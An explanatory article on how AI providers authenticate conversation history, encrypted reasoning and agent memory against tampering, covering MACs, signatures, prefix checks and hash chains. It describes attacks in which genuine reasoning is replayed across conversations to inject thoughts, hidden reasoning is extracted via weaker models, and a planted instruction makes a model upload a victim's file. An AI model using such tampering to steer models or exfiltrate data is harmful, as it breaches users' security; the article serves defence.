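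Wang and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, want developers to track prefill awareness in their leading models. *Prefill awareness*, an earlier post by members of the same team, including Africa and Souly, described the ability as shallow and inconsistent across models. Anthropic reports a related measure, susceptibility to prefills, which was slightly higher in Claude Sonnet 5 than in Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 5 also mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested. Susceptibility reflects a failure to resist a prefill more than a failure to detect one, so a model could become easier to steer with prefills while getting better at recognising them.

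## Can the surrounding system prove that a state is genuine?

The software around a model can detect altered text without relying on the model's judgment. A provider can store the conversation where customers can't edit it, or attach to each piece of state a code that stops matching if someone changes the text. These provenance checks test whether the state came from the model or system that supposedly produced it. They don't depend on what the text means, so they work as well on a harmless-looking note about a meeting room as on a harmful answer.

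### Keeping the conversation on the server

When the provider stores the conversation, the request contains no old turns to alter. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes one version, in which a developer carries the earlier reasoning forward by sending the identifier of the previous response.

How much server storage helps depends on what else the interface allows. OpenAI lets developers add and delete items in a stored conversation, and the messages it accepts can include earlier assistant responses. A developer could therefore apparently replace a genuine answer with an invented one while the conversation stays on OpenAI's server. Server storage gives better protection against people who can't use these commands, such as visitors typing into a shop's chat window.

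Customers must also be willing to leave their data with the provider. OpenAI offers organisations that have arranged for it to retain nothing an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which they store and send back. The provider then needs a way to check that the copy has not been changed.

### How an authentication code works

A message authentication code, or MAC, is a short tag that the server computes from a text and a secret key. When the text comes back, the server recomputes the tag and compares it with the original. Someone without the key can change the text but can't work out the matching tag.

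Suppose an agent's notes contain the line "Room 4 is open", and an attacker changes the last word to "shut". A toy code could replace the four letters of that word with their places in the alphabet, $m_1$ to $m_4$, and compute

$$\text{tag} = (m_1 k + m_2 k^2 + m_3 k^3 + m_4 k^4 + r) \bmod 101,$$

where $k$ and $r$ are secret. With $k = 7$ and $r = 30$, "open" (15, 16, 5, 14) gives 90 and "shut" (19, 8, 21, 20) gives 26. The altered note comes back with the old tag of 90, the server computes 26, and the check fails. An attacker who guesses a tag has a 1 in 101 chance of being right. With a 128-bit tag, a common size in practice, the chance is about 1 in $3 \times 10^{38}$.

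A digital signature does a similar job with two keys, a private one for signing and a public one that anyone can use to check the result. This matters when a dishonest gateway sits between the customer and the provider. A MAC lets the provider detect altered history, but a customer without the secret key can't use it to detect an altered reply. The customer could detect one with a digital signature that covered the visible text and the tool calls.

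### What do the providers check?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all return encrypted reasoning for customers to send back. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the format appears to be authenticated encryption, which hides the text and adds an authentication tag. As of July 2026, none of the three companies had published a detailed description of its cryptography.

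The cryptographer Matthew Green tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's versions in May and reported the results in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), on the blog Cryptography Engineering. He got an error whenever he changed any of the encrypted data. Anthropic calls its field a "signature", but Green found no sign of a true digital signature in it. The documented rules come from OpenAI's guide, Anthropic's *Thinking* and Google's *Thought signatures*.

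| Provider | What the customer receives | What the customer must send back | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A thinking block with an encrypted copy of the reasoning | The unchanged block; on newer models, also everything before it | An error, or the API drops the block |
| OpenAI | A response identifier or an encrypted reasoning item | During tool use, all items since the last user message | The guide doesn't specify; altered items caused errors in Green's tests |
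| Google | A thought signature on a function call or the last part of a reply | The signature on the first function call of each step in the current turn | An error if the signature is missing |

Google's documented rules leave the most room for forgery. The API does not enforce signatures on ordinary text or check earlier turns. Google also publishes placeholder values that switch off the check on function calls, for developers who import a conversation from another model or insert calls made by their own code. Google strongly discourages this, but an attacker could use the same values. The check therefore seems better suited to detecting software that has lost a signature than to stopping a forger.

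Anthropic's check is stricter. A customer may receive a thinking block with only a summary of the reasoning or no readable text, but the encrypted copy contains the full reasoning. If the readable field was empty, the server ignores anything the customer writes there and reconstructs the reasoning from the encrypted copy. On newer models, Anthropic also runs a prefix check, which compares the system prompt, tools and messages before a thinking block with those present when Claude produced it. If they differ, the error message usually identifies what changed, according to Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking*.

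The prefix check covers some visible text indirectly. Suppose Claude thinks, calls a booking tool, reads the result, thinks again and answers. If someone alters the tool result, the second thinking block fails the check because the result came before it. Altering only the final answer causes no failure, since no thinking block follows it.

A customer can also avoid the check by removing the thinking blocks. Anthropic lets developers omit them from earlier turns once any tool use has finished, and suggests stripping them as one way to clear an error. Someone who forges a whole conversation can leave them out. The check prevents a customer from combining Claude's genuine reasoning with an altered conversation history, but it doesn't authenticate the conversation. Authenticating the reasoning field wouldn't stop the imitation reasoning that Brůna and colleagues placed in Gemini's visible answer,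 either.

### Replaying genuine reasoning

An authentication tag alone proves only that the provider's system produced the block at some point. Green copied unaltered blocks from one session into another, and both companies accepted them, even when the second session was on a different account. In one test, a social security number from the reasoning in one GPT-5.5 session appeared in the output of a session on another account. Green concluded that each company was probably using a single key for all its customers.

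Anthropic replied that it saw no security implications in the replays, and OpenAI said it could not reproduce the report. In August, Panfilov and colleagues demonstrated more serious consequences and found the same weakness at Google. Reasoning blocks from one model also worked in many other models from the same provider. All six Gemini models in the team's compatibility test could read one another's reasoning, and GPT-5.6 models could read reasoning from earlier GPT models.

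An attacker can use replay to carry out thought injection without forging anything. They can take genuine reasoning in which a model agreed to a harmless request and insert it into a conversation about a harmful request. The tag is still valid even though the reasoning came from a different conversation.

The main attack used replay to read hidden reasoning. The researchers sent a strong model's encrypted block to a weaker model from the same company and got the weaker model to copy out the contents. In a later summary, Panfilov and colleagues report that 82% to 89% of the recovered traces were within 5% of their original length. Similar length doesn't prove that every word was right, but the method also recovered 182 credentials, such as passwords, from 315,320 blocks in public agent logs. The people who published those logs couldn't have removed only the secrets, because they couldn't read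 the blocks.

Encryption can also hide tampering from its victim. In a proof of concept, the researchers put a malicious instruction into a genuine reasoning block in a session that someone else then resumed. When the victim asked for a script to edit a presentation, the model treated the instruction as its own earlier reasoning and wrote a script that also uploaded the file to the attacker's server. The instruction never appeared in the visible conversation. The researchers don't report a success rate, so it is unclear how reliably the attack would work.

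### Tying a block to its conversation

To prevent replay, the provider can include the block's original setting in the tag. A simplified version is

$$\text{tag} = \mathrm{MAC}_K\big(r, H(c), m, a\big),$$

where $K$ is the secret key, $r$ is the reasoning, $m$ the model and $a$ the account. $H(c)$ is a hash, a short fingerprint of everything that came before the reasoning. If someone moves the block to another conversation, $H(c)$ changes and the check fails, even though $r$ is the same.

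According to Panfilov and colleagues' summary, the providers have since tightened their checks along these lines, and the published attacks no longer work. Protection still varies across Anthropic's products, according to its documentation.

| Claude model | Default prefix check | Can another, unlinked account use the block? |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | All accounts | No |
| Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Accounts created from 31 August 2026 | No |
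| Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 | Accounts created from 31 August 2026 | Sometimes |

"Sometimes" is there because the API can also drop blocks from an account that is no longer in good standing. An older account using Opus 5.5 therefore has no prefix check by default and may be able to use another account's reasoning. According to Anthropic, every Claude model can still read blocks from Opus 4.8 and many earlier models. Other safeguards may still block the published attacks on these models. For example, Anthropic mentions classifiers that look for attempts to extract reasoning.

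The two restrictions stop different attacks. If an attacker shares an entire session, the prefix check passes, because nothing before the planted reasoning has changed. But the conversation must then still include whatever persuaded the model to write the malicious instruction, and the victim might notice it. Tying the block to an account stops the attack between strangers, because the API drops the reasoning, but it doesn't stop the attack between colleagues whose accounts are linked.

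Neither restriction prevents someone from rewinding a conversation. The first five turns of a genuine ten-turn conversation are still genuine, and each block in them follows the right history. Developers need to rewind to regenerate an answer, but rewinding also lets an attacker try again from the same point.

### Can an agent's memory carry the same protection?

A harness can attach an authentication code to each note and log entry it saves for an agent. Someone who then edits the memory file can't produce a valid code for a false note about Room 4, so the harness would reject the note before the agent read it.

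Separate tags don't reveal that a note is missing, though. An attacker could delete the note recording that Room 4 had reopened and leave the older one saying it was closed. Linking each tag to the one before it makes such a deletion detectable:

$$\text{tag}_i = \mathrm{MAC}_K\big(i, \text{note}_i, \text{tag}_{i-1}\big).$$

Removing a note from the middle of the chain breaks the next link, but removing the most recent notes goes undetected because the rest of the chain is still valid. Restoring an older copy of the whole memory goes undetected for the same reason. To detect either attack, the harness has to keep the latest tag somewhere the attacker can't change it. The key also needs separate protection, since an intruder who finds it next to the notes can sign anything.

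The harness will also sign a false note if the agent itself saves it, for example after reading a colleague's message. But the system can record that message as the note's source and include this label in the tag. Someone who later edits the database then can't relabel the note as coming from the booking system without invalidating the tag.

Sources become harder to track when the agent writes new notes based on old ones, which is how laundering happens. One remedy is to give each new note the sources of everything the agent read while writing it, and to trust the note only as much as the least trusted of those sources. If a note turns out to be false, the harness can then find every record it may have influenced.

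Anthropic similarly recommends that a developer who removes injected text from a conversation's history also remove every thinking block after the text first appeared, because the hidden reasoning may repeat it. Some of those blocks may have had nothing to do with the injection, but the developer can't read them to find out. Applying the same caution to an agent's memory could eventually leave nearly every note labeled untrusted, because most would have some connection to a web page or an outside message.

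### What does a valid tag leave open?

A valid tag doesn't make the text true or safe. If a model writes 42 + 14 = 54 by itself, the provider will authenticate the mistake along with the rest of the reasoning. It will also authenticate a plan that an agent changed because of a hostile web page.

The check also misses changes to the cached keys and values, because these changes leave the text and its tag intact. Anyone who runs an open-weight model locally can skip the check, as they can other defenses that run in the surrounding software.

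### What do these checks cost developers?

Many ordinary programs edit a conversation as it grows, by summarising old turns to save space, inserting temporary reminders, or changing the available tools. These edits can cause an error on models with the prefix check. Developers can have the API drop the affected reasoning instead, but Anthropic warns that this can significantly increase the number of tokens the model writes, and recommends it only as a stopgap.

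Anthropic's longer-term solution is to do more of the editing on its own servers, where it doesn't trigger the check. One trial feature summarises older turns there, and another lets developers add or remove tools without rewriting the history. This moves more of the harness's work to the provider, which may inconvenience developers who want to switch companies.

Checks can also reject genuine state. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) reports that on 23 January 2026, some customers who moved conversations between cloud platforms that offer Claude got invalid-signature errors. Anthropic fixed the problem for new requests within hours, but conversations containing replies from that period could still fail on another platform.

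The loss of prefill created a different problem for developers who had used it to control the format of a reply. A developer who needed JSON, for example, could write the opening bracket and let the model continue. The usual replacement is structured output, in which the developer supplies a description of the required format and the software allows only tokens that fit it. In a common implementation, the probability of the next token becomes

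$$P'(y_t) \propto P_M(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\,\mathbf{1}[y_t \text{ fits the format}].$$

For JSON, this is more dependable than a prefill because it enforces the format throughout the reply, not just at the start. But a format that includes exact wording could force the model into much the same opening as a prefill, so providers may need to limit what developers can specify. Anthropic also warns that Haiku 5.5 may skip a tool call it needs if the developer requests JSON output with thinking switched off.

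Structured output is less useful for developers who used prefill to set a tone or finish an interrupted reply. They can describe the tone in the instructions, though the model may not follow them exactly. For some interrupted replies, Anthropic recommends sending the partial turn back unchanged and adding a new user message. The model then begins a new turn instead of continuing mid-sentence, so it has another chance to refuse, and the developer may have to join two pieces of text.
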